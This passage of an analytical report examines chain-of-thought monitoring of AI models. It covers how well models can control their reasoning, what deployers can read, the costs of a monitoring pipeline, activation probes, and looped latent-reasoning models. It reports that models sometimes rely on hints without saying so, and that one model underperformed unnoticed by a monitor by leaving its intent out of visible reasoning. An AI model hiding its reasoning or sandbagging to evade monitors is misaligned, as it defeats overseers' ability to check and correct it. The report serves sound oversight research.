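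Flagship models probably don't get the same benefit, because large developers favour hard problems and long responses, which led to lower scores in experiments on the smaller model. Training on hard problems gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Allowing responses of up to 8,192 tokens during training gave 0.29, compared with 0.36 for 4,096. Z.ai chose maths and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved, and DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens. However, the researchers think hard problems led to low scores because the small model solved them too rarely to learn much, and a stronger model might not have that difficulty.

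Both models were also less monitorable on harder test problems. This is some evidence against the argument that hard tasks force a model to show its reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model that can't solve a problem may rely on the hint without mentioning it.

### Whether models can control what they write

CoT monitoring is also safer if models can't easily change how they reason when they have a motive to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks by researchers at OpenAI and three universities that measures how far a model can shape its chain of thought when instructed to. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with an instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to reason in lowercase only, avoid a word the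 problem naturally calls for, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

OpenAI reports how well 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, with current frontier models scoring from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* attributes the 0.1% score to DeepSeek R1 but gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's maximum is probably lower because its range leaves out older models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old by then. Models followed such instructions much better in their final output, scoring from 37.8% to 69.3%.

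The failures did not come from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times. Stronger models often mentioned the instruction in their reasoning even when told not to, and a monitor could easily catch these mentions.

Several things affected the scores:

- **Model size.** In two families of open-weight models, larger models had more control, though the effect weakened at larger sizes.
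- **Reinforcement learning.** The score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open research model, fell by more than a factor of ten over its training.
- **Length.** Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- **Knowing about the monitor.** Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points.

The researchers also used automated search to find prompts that gave models more control. The prompts helped on the instructions used in the search but hardly at all on new types of instructions.

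R1's score is striking because DeepSeek deliberately graded its chain of thought and has published nothing about monitoring it. DeepSeek may have unintentionally made R1's reasoning hard to manipulate through heavy reinforcement learning on checkable problems. But a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase on request might still be able to leave out an incriminating fact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the tests are only a proxy for that ability. The study also didn't examine fine-tuning, which might increase control and which anyone can try on an open-weight model. OpenAI's later results for Astra show that control isn't guaranteed to stay low.

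### What else developers use the text for

DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to make R1's reasoning readable, without giving monitoring as a reason. Developers have several other uses for readable reasoning.

**Training smaller models.** DeepSeek used R1's reasoning to train smaller models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama, and these did better than the original instruction-tuned versions. This was possible because the reasoning was text, which any language model can learn from. A Llama model could not use R1's internal vectors. Alibaba says distilling Qwen3's smaller models took a tenth of the GPU hours that full four-stage training would have needed. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's use of the same approach for models that also process images.

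DeepSeek's staff clearly read R1-Zero's reasoning, because they noticed that it mixed languages and that the model had suddenly begun to write "wait" more often when it reconsidered a step. They were studying how the model learned rather than looking for misbehaviour, so this isn't CoT monitoring. But it shows that a developer can depend on reading its models' reasoning without building monitors.

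At least three of Alibaba's six training-data filters, those for guesswork, inconsistency and mixed language, require readable reasoning. Z.ai kept mistakes in its fine-tuning examples but excluded them from the training signal, so that the model could learn to recover from an error without learning to make it. That requires finding where each mistake begins and ends, which is much easier when the steps are written down.

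A Qwen3 user can turn reasoning off or limit its length. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops its reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer now, and the model answers from what it has written so far. In long coding sessions, GLM-5 keeps its earlier reasoning so that it doesn't have to work everything out again. Storing reasoning as text takes little space because a token is far smaller than a vector.

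The software used to run open-weight models is designed for models that produce tokens. GLM-5, for example, uses speculative decoding, in which a small extra component predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them all in one pass. On Z.ai's own prompts, the average accepted length was 2.76 tokens. A model in Coconut's latent mode produces no tokens to predict. A full-bandwidth transformer does produce tokens, but it needs the top-layer vector from each position before it can process the next, so it couldn't check several predictions at once in the usual way. Z.ai also optimised GLM-5 for seven Chinese chip platforms and would have to repeat some of that work for a new architecture.

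### A switching cost without monitors

These uses add up to a switching cost that applies even to a developer with no monitors. How much of it remains depends on the kind of latent reasoning:

| Use | With a small loop and a written chain of thought | With full latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training smaller models | Still works | Works on answers, but the reasoning has no tokens to copy |
| Debugging | Works for the written steps | Depends on probes or on translating vectors |
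| Filtering training data | Works for the written steps | Limited to answers and actions |
| Product features | Still work | Length limits could apply to latent steps, but users have nothing to read |
| Serving software | Needs changes for the loops and the cache | Needs much more rebuilding |

A small loop leaves most of these uses intact. It may shorten the chain of thought, which would leave engineers and filters with less text to check, but many developers would welcome shorter reasoning because it is cheaper to run.

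The cost can be added to the earlier inequality as a term *U*, so that a developer switches when

*G* + *S* > *M* + *R* + *L* + *U*

In the invented example, the developer that had never monitored its models faced costs of 3 and benefits of 15 from full latent reasoning, so *U* would have to be greater than 12 to deter it from switching. A small loop had benefits of only 7, but *U* would be close to zero. Commercial uses of the text may therefore delay full latent reasoning at companies with no interest in monitoring, but they give those companies little reason to avoid a looped transformer.

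Closed developers also distil, debug and filter, so *U* applies to them too. It is probably larger for open-weight developers, whose users can see the raw reasoning and build on it. This narrows the gap between the two groups somewhat, though a developer with monitors also has *M* and *R* to lose.

These uses give developers more reason to keep written reasoning than to keep it useful to a monitor. A smaller model can learn from reasoning that omits the real reason for an answer, and users may prefer a chain of thought that reads well to one that openly states the model's reasons. A developer that keeps written reasoning only for these uses has no commercial incentive to avoid grading it, and may have some incentive to grade it.

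## Monitoring by those who run open-weight models

A company that runs an open-weight model can monitor the model's chain of thought even if the developer never has. The company's own software processes every token the model generates, along with the internal vectors used to compute it. Customers of closed services see much less, so they would lose almost no monitoring ability if models moved to latent reasoning, while companies that run open-weight models would lose a good deal.

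### What deployers can see

People who run open-weight models can easily get the reasoning text. LightLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a default-on setting that puts the reasoning in a separate field from the answer, according to its documentation page *Reasoning Parser*. The program can handle the formats of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models, among others.

It also supports gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host these models to return the raw chain of thought unless the customer opts out. It says OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this for now. OpenAI therefore shows or hides the reasoning depending on how it releases the model.

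| How the deployer gets the model | Reasoning it can read | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs open weights itself | All of it | Yes |
| DeepSeek's API | All of it | No |
| Anthropic's API | A summary | No |
| OpenAI's API | A summary, if the customer asks for one | No |
| Google's Gemini API | A summary, if the customer turns it on | No |
| xAI's API, for Grok 4.7 | A summary | No |

The entries for the hosted services come from DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, which covers xAI's Grok models. The OpenAI page describes GPT-5.5. Vercel, whose gateway forwards requests to many developers' models, documents a summary option alongside an example request to Astra, which suggests the policy hasn't changed.

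Anthropic has increasingly restricted access to its models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an earlier version of its documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned a summary, and customers with a rare need for the full text could ask the sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* likewise told customers of Amazon's cloud service to contact their account team. Anthropic now says that no display setting returns the raw text, and its newest models leave out even the summary by default. The customer pays for all the reasoning tokens but receives them only as an encrypted copy, which it has to send back unchanged so that the model can carry on where it stopped.

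A summary is a poor basis for monitoring. Anthropic uses a different model to write it, and that model could easily omit the one sentence a monitor needed. Summaries also go missing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that left summaries empty on several GPT-5 models. Another thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, contains reports of missing or blank summaries in OpenAI's coding tool and in other companies' tools. If a monitor treats an empty summary as a clean one, it will pass every session with this fault.

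A customer might instead ask the model to reason in its visible answer. Some Claude models may refuse if the request asks for their internal reasoning, and visible reasoning is also harder to monitor. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared the two kinds of reasoning in six models. In one test, models that knew about a monitor tried to underperform without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output and 8% of the time when it reasoned in its hidden thinking, mainly because it left statements of its intent out of the visible reasoning.

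A customer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company may see less of the model's reasoning than one who runs it on their own machines. Tencent Cloud, for example, returns DeepSeek's reasoning in a separate field but says that most other models, in a group that includes GLM, don't expose theirs.

### A monitoring pipeline

Suppose a company runs an open-weight coding agent on its own servers. It could monitor the agent's reasoning as follows:

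1. **Capture the trace.** The serving software separates the reasoning from the answer and stores it with the agent's commands and their results. It should raise an error when the reasoning is missing. LightLLM's documentation lists several ordinary causes, such as choosing the wrong parser or failing to read a stream of text to the end.
2. **Score it.** A second model reads the trace, along with instructions about what to look for, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it is.
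3. **Set a threshold.** The company runs the monitor on sessions it has already checked, including some with planted misbehaviour, and chooses the score above which the monitor raises an alert.
4. **Escalate.** For a risky command, the software can hold the agent until a stronger model or a person has looked at the alert. For everything else, someone can review the session later.

Each step can fail. Yang, Wu and colleagues note in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that the trace may be unfaithful. Planted misbehaviour may also look different from real misbehaviour, and then the threshold will be wrong.

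Holding an agent's commands for approval also delays its work. CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* reports that engineers at the bank Revolut began complaining once GLM took more than five seconds to start responding. A monitor that has to approve every command before it runs would use up some of those five seconds, so a deployer would probably hold only a few kinds of command and check the rest afterwards.

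### False alarms cost more than tokens

Nobody knows how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use, so the rates in this example are assumptions. Say that 2,000 engineers each run 20 sessions a day, which makes 40,000 sessions, and that one session in 10,000 contains something the company would want to stop. That is four a day. The monitor catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions:

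- real cases flagged: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2
- false alarms: 39,996 × 0.01 ≈ 400

About one alert in 126 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, the reviews take 67 hours a day, or the full-time work of about eight people. Because nearly all the alerts would be false, these reviewers might well start to dismiss them without reading them properly.

The company could raise the threshold so that the monitor catches, say, only half of the real cases but wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000. Or it could keep the lower threshold and have a stronger model check every alert, passing on, say, 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones.

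| Setting | Real cases flagged, out of 4 a day | False alarms a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 3.2 | 400 | 67 hours |
| High threshold | 2.0 | 4 | 1 hour |
| Low threshold and a second check | 2.9 | 8 | 1.8 hours |

The second check looks like the best choice here, but the calculation assumes that the stronger model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both models flag the same harmless security work, the reviewers will get many more than eight false alarms.

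A deployer who chooses a threshold by its benchmark score can choose the wrong one. The metric from *Monitoring Monitorability*, g-mean², gives the true positive and true negative rates the same weight, but a deployer sees thousands of harmless sessions for each harmful one. The low threshold scores 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 on this metric and the high one about 0.5, although most companies would find the high threshold far more practical.

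Tokens would cost less than human review. OpenAI says its reasoning models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. If each of the 40,000 daily sessions used 20,000 tokens, the monitor would read 800 million tokens a day. Revolut reportedly runs GLM for about $0.30 per million tokens, and at that price the reading would cost $240 a day. At commercial prices, which TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* puts at roughly ten times as much, it would cost about $2,400. The second check would add about 1% to the number of tokens, because it covers only the flagged sessions. At $50 an hour, 67 hours of review would cost about $3,400.

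Revolut's price may not include all of its costs, and a monitor that also read the agent's commands and their results would process several times as much text. Even so, a company that can afford to run the agent can probably afford to have a model read the agent's reasoning. Whether it can afford to act on the monitor's findings depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

### Who does this

There is little public evidence that deployers monitor chains of thought, and no public survey seems to measure how many do. Companies have mostly published information about tools they offer. Vercel, for example, tells customers of Grok 4.20 that they can inspect and log its reasoning traces for debugging and auditing. This shows that Vercel thinks some customers might want the traces, but not that anyone reads them. Many companies also use guard models, which screen prompts and answers for prohibited content,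 but these monitor chains of thought only if they also read the reasoning.

Revolut is the best-documented case of a large company running a Chinese open-weight model on hardware it controls. It began with GLM-5.1 in April 2026 and later moved to GLM-5.3, using 56 Nvidia chips in the United States. David Abitbol, who runs its AI infrastructure, has praised the models for being auditable. According to CzechCrunch, his safeguards include running agents in a sandbox that allows only permitted commands and having a human always oversee the work. No outlet covering the move reports whether Revolut reads GLM's reasoning.

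It may do so without saying so, since banks rarely publish their security arrangements. But the safeguards Abitbol described don't need readable reasoning. A list of permitted commands works the same way for a model that reasons in vectors.

Abitbol says Revolut now pays a tenth of what it spent on Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an analysis cited by CzechCrunch, that figure excludes cloud, staff and monitoring costs. This is the only mention of monitoring costs in the press coverage, and "monitoring" could easily mean watching for slow or broken servers, so it is not evidence that Revolut reads chains of thought.

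### Monitoring without the written reasoning

If a developer switched to latent reasoning, a deployer with the weights could still inspect the model's activations. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much of the ability to monitor the model this would preserve. They concluded that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model writes out its reasoning.

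The researchers compared four versions of a model with one billion parameters. One wrote out its reasoning and another answered directly. The other two reasoned in vectors, one using CODI and the other SIM-CoT, a variant that trains an extra decoder to turn each vector back into a written step. They gave each model maths problems and common-sense questions, with and without a hint, a remark from the user suggesting the correct answer. As in OpenAI's intervention evaluations, the monitor had to detect the hint's effect. It was shown only the run with the hint.

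Using the correct answer as the hint makes it harder for a monitor to tell whether the model relied on it, because the model might have reached the same answer alone. If the hint were wrong, the monitor could usually tell by checking whether the model's answer matched it.

The released CODI model for maths did worse with the hint (30.7% correct) than without it (55.5%). The researchers therefore trained all the models to exploit hints. CODI then scored 94.5% with the hint and 54.4% without it, so it relied on the hint often enough to test whether that reliance could be detected.

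On maths questions, the written reasoning helped monitors because it often revealed that the model had relied on the hint. When the model had relied on it, its answer contradicted the last step of its own calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it hadn't. The reasoning gave monitors little advantage on common-sense questions. Many lines of reasoning can support the same answer to such a question, so the model could write a plausible argument for the hinted one. The researchers looked for answers that the reasoning never mentioned, and found them in only 26% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and 7% where it hadn't.

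On maths, translating the vectors into their most likely tokens worked about as well as reading written reasoning. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did not improve the monitors' scores. On the common-sense questions, the decoder kept repeating an uninformative pattern that began with "People".

Probes on the model's activations were the best monitors in most cases. The table scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ferreira and colleagues report the scores on new datasets and the change from the familiar ones. The scores on familiar datasets were calculated from those two figures.

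| How the model reasons | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Not at all | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The results on familiar questions support the paper's conclusion. But on the new common-sense questions, the probes lost much more accuracy on the models that reasoned in vectors, and for SIM-CoT they did barely better than guessing. This matters to deployers because their users constantly bring tasks the probes weren't trained on.

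Probes are also harder to set up. To train one, the researchers needed labelled examples, which they got by running every question with and without the hint. A deployer can't easily do that for sabotage. To monitor written reasoning, by contrast, the researchers only had to give it to an ordinary language model and tell the model what to look for. This monitor scored 0.87 on the new maths problems, the same as the probe trained for CODI.

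The last row of the table shows that a model that did no reasoning could still exploit the hint, and that a probe caught it about as well as it caught the other models. Exploiting the hint therefore takes no planning, which limits what the study can show about dangerous behaviour. The safety argument for written reasoning concerns tasks that a model can't do without long reasoning, and the experiment included none. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one small model, trained it to show the behaviour and did not look at recurrent depth. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* argues that monitorability should be judged on agents doing realistic tasks while another model reads their reasoning, rather than on simple question answering.

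Still, if access to activations is as valuable as the study suggests, a company that runs its own model would keep a useful way to monitor it after a switch to latent reasoning. Customers of DeepSeek's API would be worse off, because they can read the reasoning text but can't inspect the activations, and Anthropic's customers already can't do either.

### Whether deployers can deter a switch

A deployer that monitors a model's chain of thought would bear part of the loss from latent reasoning. But the developer chooses the architecture, and it has a commercial reason to care about the deployer's loss only if that leads to lost business or a damaged reputation for the developer.

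Suppose customers who read the reasoning provide 5% of a developer's revenue, and half of them would leave after a switch to latent reasoning. The developer would lose 2.5% of its revenue. A fairly small saving on running its models could offset that.

A deployer's threat to leave is probably even weaker when it runs the weights itself, because it doesn't need to buy tokens from the developer. According to Xataka, Chinese laboratories use open models to attract attention and charge for subscriptions and API access. If Revolut moved to another model, Z.ai would lose some prestige but perhaps not much income.

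Buyers' past choices suggest that few of them insist on readable reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to many companies that can't see the models' raw reasoning. Revolut moved from a model that hides its reasoning to one that shows it, but mainly to save money, after some engineers had run up bills of $1,000 to $10,000 a month. If a looped model were even cheaper, buyers would have the same reason to choose it.

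Staying on an older model is a stronger option, at least for a company that holds the weights, because nobody can withdraw them. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa* contrasts this with June 2026, when a US government decision suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks. A company that rents access to an open-weight model has less control, because the host can retire the model. The hosting company Doubleword retired GLM-5.1 on 30 October 2026 and recommended GLM-5.3 instead, according to Doubleword's *GLM-5.1*.

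Revolut must wait for now, because Z.ai hasn't released GLM-5.4's weights or said when it will. Revolut also has a reason unrelated to safety to be cautious about switching, since some of its server tuning might not carry over to a looped model. That work took months and cut the wait for a first response from more than ten seconds to 1.6. But GLM-5.4 can handle images, whereas Revolut now sends image tasks to other companies' models because GLM-5.3 can't. The longer a deployer keeps an older model, the more such improvements it misses, and Revolut replaced GLM-5.1 within months.

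A deployer buying access to a model, such as a bank or government, could also demand the full chain of thought, monitorability results and notice of any change in architecture. This would work best for buyers large enough to negotiate, but there is little sign so far of any doing it. Companies that download open weights usually accept a public licence instead of negotiating a contract, and the licence may impose conditions on them. For example, the security review in GLM-5.3's licence applies to providers with revenue above $10 billion.

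Even a determined deployer would have trouble objecting to a small loop, because the model would still write a chain of thought, the parser would still find it and the monitor would still return a score. The deployer might notice a change only if it repeated its tests with planted misbehaviour and found that the monitor caught less of it. Full latent reasoning would be obvious, because the reasoning field would be empty and any product that displayed the reasoning would stop working. Deployers, particularly paying API customers who have no activations to fall back on, might therefore put some pressure on a developer that removed the text altogether. They probably wouldn't deter one that only added a few loops.

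## Who publishes research on latent reasoning

Developers can adopt latent reasoning without inventing their own methods, because researchers have already published many. By April 2026, they had also published at least four surveys of these methods. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (July 2025), Zhu, Peng and colleagues give the usual motivation, that a written token carries far less information than a vector. They put the gap at about 2,700 times, but this compares storage space, not how much of the vector a model can use. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites an earlier survey from May 2025, and Li, Fu and colleagues published *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* in September 2025.

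Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, divide the field's history into four stages and call the one that began in December 2025 an "outbreak". Their list of methods for modifying a model after its initial training gives a rough measure of growth. Of its 38 entries, 3 are dated from November 2024 to March 2025, 6 from April to July 2025, 12 from August to November 2025, and 17 from December 2025 to March 2026. They chose which methods to list and included work on images and robots, so the trend is more informative than the totals.

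In at least 20 of the 38 entries, the first or only model the researchers modified is an Alibaba Qwen model, and in at least 8 it is a Meta Llama model. Alibaba therefore contributes to this research by publishing weights, whether or not its own staff work on latent reasoning.

### Where the authors work

American companies were early publishers. Meta researchers did much of the work on Coconut, and most of the authors of *Universal Transformers* worked at Google or DeepMind. The website LabIndex also attributes *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) to Google. That study looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the effective depth:

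accuracy = α log(depth) + β

Under this formula, going from 4 layers to 8 helps as much as going from 24 to 48. On a set of basic reasoning tasks, looping had 1.19 times the effect of adding the same depth in new layers.

Universities and public institutes have done much of the work on recurrent depth. Huginn came from the University of Maryland, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and research institutes in Tübingen. The German looping experiment that The Decoder covered came from the Lamarr Institute, Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn.

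Nineteen Asian institutions contributed to *The Latent Space*. Two are in Singapore, two are in Hong Kong, and most of the rest are in mainland China, including Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities. Tencent's Hunyuan group is also on the list, but helping to write a survey is weak evidence that Tencent is building latent reasoning models. ByteDance has done more of the research itself. LabIndex credits it with a design called the Parallel Loop Transformer, and ByteDance researchers led work on a looped model released openly in October 2025.

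### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a looped language model, in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Of the 33 authors, 18 listed ByteDance's Seed research group as an affiliation, some of them alongside a university. The paper lists ten other institutions, including Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, Peking University, the University of Manchester and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Rui-Jie Zhu, who proposed the project and led the initial training, listed both ByteDance and the University of California, Santa Cruz. He is also the first author of *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was one of Ouro's supervisors. Someone tallying research by country could reasonably count Ouro as Chinese, American, Canadian or British.

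Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times for each token. After loop *t*, a small component called the exit gate reads the top-layer vector and outputs a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability that the model first stops after loop *t* is

*p*(*t*) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop gets whatever probability remains. Suppose the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The four stopping probabilities are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The software adds them up as it goes and stops when the total reaches a threshold chosen by whoever runs the model. With a threshold of 0.5 it stops after the second loop, where the total is 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.8 it stops after the third, at 0.84.

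The researchers trained the gate in two stages. They first trained it together with the rest of the model to minimise

loss = Σ *p*(*t*) *L*(*t*) − β *H*(*p*)

where *L*(*t*) is the prediction error after loop *t*, and *H*(*p*) is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its stopping probability across the loops. Without the entropy term, the gate would drift towards always using every loop. Later loops predict a little better, so the gate favours them, which gives them more training and makes them better still.

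The researchers then froze the language model and taught the gate to continue only when another loop was worth the computation. The target probability of continuing was

*w* = σ(50 × (*I* − 0.005))

where *I* is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the prediction error, or zero if it didn't. A loop that cuts the error by 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. A useless loop gives 0.44, which is only a mild push towards stopping. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the trained gate reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% for all four.

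Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times Huginn's total. They began with eight loops but cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens because training had become unstable. They made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers to get 48, so with four loops it runs 192 layers per token. They fine-tuned both models on about 8.3 million examples, mostly of maths and code, to produce reasoning versions, which write a chain of thought as well as looping. Reinforcement learning brought no significant further gain. One problem was that the fast software for generating practice answers requires a fixed number of layers, and the exit gate makes the number vary.

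The table compares Ouro with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in percentages of correct answers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Version | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Base | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder) | Base | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | Base | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | Base | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
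| AIME 2024 | Reasoning | 65.0 | 61.3 | 64.7 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Reasoning | 46.3 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 45.5 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 59.1 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that Ouro matches leading models of up to 12 billion parameters is generous. The base models do very well at maths for their size, but the larger reasoning model scores clearly below Qwen3-8B on AIME and GPQA. Ouro also saves parameters rather than computation, since running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 10.4 billion once, more than Qwen3-8B needs. And because the models were trained on different data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

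Smaller controlled experiments in the same paper do isolate the effect of looping. Models stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter whether or not they looped. On arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, a two-layer model got 7.5% right when run once and 78.0% when looped six times. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the looped model, got 34.8%. Looping therefore seems to help a model combine stored knowledge without increasing how much it can store.

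Users can't get better answers from Ouro just by increasing the number of loops. When the researchers ran the larger reasoning model with eight loops instead of four, its OlympiadBench score fell from 76.4% to 39.3%.

To save memory, Zhu and colleagues tried caching only the final loop's values while Ouro writes, and its GSM8K score fell only from 78.92% to 78.85%. Caching this way would make opaque serial depth grow with the length of the response, as would the cache sharing that Geiping and colleagues proposed for Huginn. Zhu and colleagues don't raise this consequence for monitoring.

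### Looping a finished model

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests adding loops to an existing model without retraining it. If this worked well, a developer's choice of architecture would matter less, because any deployer could add loops to an open-weight model.

The researchers, at the University of Texas at Austin, found that simply repeating a few middle layers usually makes a model worse, because the later layers expect the output of a single pass. They therefore took smaller steps. If *g*(*x*) is the output of the chosen layers for input *x*, each of *K* passes updates the vectors by

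*x* ← *x* + (1/*K*) × (*g*(*x*) − *x*)

With *K* = 2, for example, each pass moves the vectors half as far as the layers normally would. The researchers then blend the result with that of an ordinary single pass.

Across 45 combinations of model and test, accuracy rose by more than 0.3 percentage points in 27, stayed within 0.3 points in 12 and fell by more than 0.3 points in 6. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters gained at most 1.14 points, on CommonsenseQA, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. The larger model's result may be more reliable because the researchers fixed the position of the loop before scoring it, whereas their main tables show the best configuration for each family of models.

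The gains were largest on knowledge-heavy questions, which is surprising because Ouro's experiments and the German ones found that looping helps least on those. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes an independent test from October 2026 that found no gain. The company, based in Vilnius, tried the method on Qwen3.8-27B and on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion for each token.

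Every looped version of the 27B model scored 0.15 to 0.59 points below the original on the full set of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. For Flash-Next, Digisensus tried 34 settings on 1,000 questions. The best gained 0.7 points, which could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.39). The two most promising settings then gained only 0.3 and 0.1 points on 3,000 questions.

The test had produced a misleading result. Flash-Next often began its reply with "To" instead of an answer letter, and looping made it more likely to start with a letter, which raised the probability of the wrong letters as well as the correct one. In one setting, the letters' total probability rose by 7.75 points, but the model's ability to choose among them improved by only 0.15.

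Digisensus turned off the models' written reasoning, so its results don't show how looping would affect a model that writes a chain of thought. Both models also use a kind of layer that Chen and colleagues hadn't tested. Still, the two studies suggest that looping a large model is unlikely to help much without further training. The decision to use looping therefore rests mainly with developers and others who can afford to retrain a model.

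### What publication reveals about developers

A publication record is a poor guide to which company will switch first. None of the papers in this map comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. The September 2026 reports of recurrent depth in a flagship model were about OpenAI, although the papers available in August might have suggested ByteDance or Meta. Closed laboratories can work on a method for years without disclosing it. Companies can also publish research on a method without using it in their products. Ouro is a small research model and doesn't show that ByteDance's commercial models loop.

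Affiliations also show where people worked when they wrote a paper, and researchers take what they know with them when they move. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote *Universal Transformers* while at Google, later joined OpenAI. Some authors, like Zhu, are affiliated with both a company and a university.

Publication is better evidence of what other developers can now do easily. The Ouro team released its models' weights. A modified version hosted by FriendliAI has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and fixes a caching fault. The project page for *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* announced support for two popular serving programs on 30 October 2025. Someone outside the project has since written a separate implementation, *LoopLM*.

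Other researchers have taken up problems that Ouro left open. According to Yu and colleagues, by February 2026 a method called RLTT was applying reinforcement learning to the larger Ouro model by spreading the reward across its internal steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied looping to a code-writing model in *LoopCoder*. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) cites work on combining loops with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (November 2026) cites papers on training recipes and faster text generation.

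This work helps a second developer avoid some expensive mistakes, such as training an unstable eight-loop design on trillions of tokens. It raises *G* in the switching inequality for every developer by lowering the engineering cost. But it matters most for a developer that doesn't monitor chains of thought, because engineering cost may have been the main thing stopping it from switching. How much the work helps at full scale is uncertain, since lessons from a model with 2.6 billion parameters may not apply to one a hundred times larger.

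### Whether the papers discuss monitorability

Papers that propose methods mostly treat readable reasoning as a source of inefficiency. Chen and colleagues don't discuss monitorability in the main text of their paper. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* acknowledges that a chain of thought makes a model easier to interpret, but presents language as a bottleneck to overcome. Yu and colleagues write more explicitly that vectors make it "inherently difficult" for people to evaluate, control and interpret what a model is doing. They treat this as a technical challenge for the field rather than a reason to hold back.

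The Ouro paper's safety section doesn't discuss monitoring the written chain of thought. It argues that the loops are a more faithful record of how the model decides. Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro whether pairs of questions meant the same thing and read off a provisional answer after each loop. The answers after the second and fourth loops matched for only 361 of 1,000 pairs, which they take as evidence that the later loops contribute to the decision. By contrast, a simple probe could predict the final answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking almost perfectly, which they take to mean that its written reasoning hardly affected the result.

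This shows that the loops influence the answer, but not that anyone can tell from them why the answer changed. It also raises a doubt about another of the paper's proposals, to screen the output of an early loop for safety before the user sees anything. That works only if early and final outputs usually agree, and on this test they disagreed nearly two-thirds of the time. The dataset contains many ambiguous questions, so agreement may be higher on other tasks.

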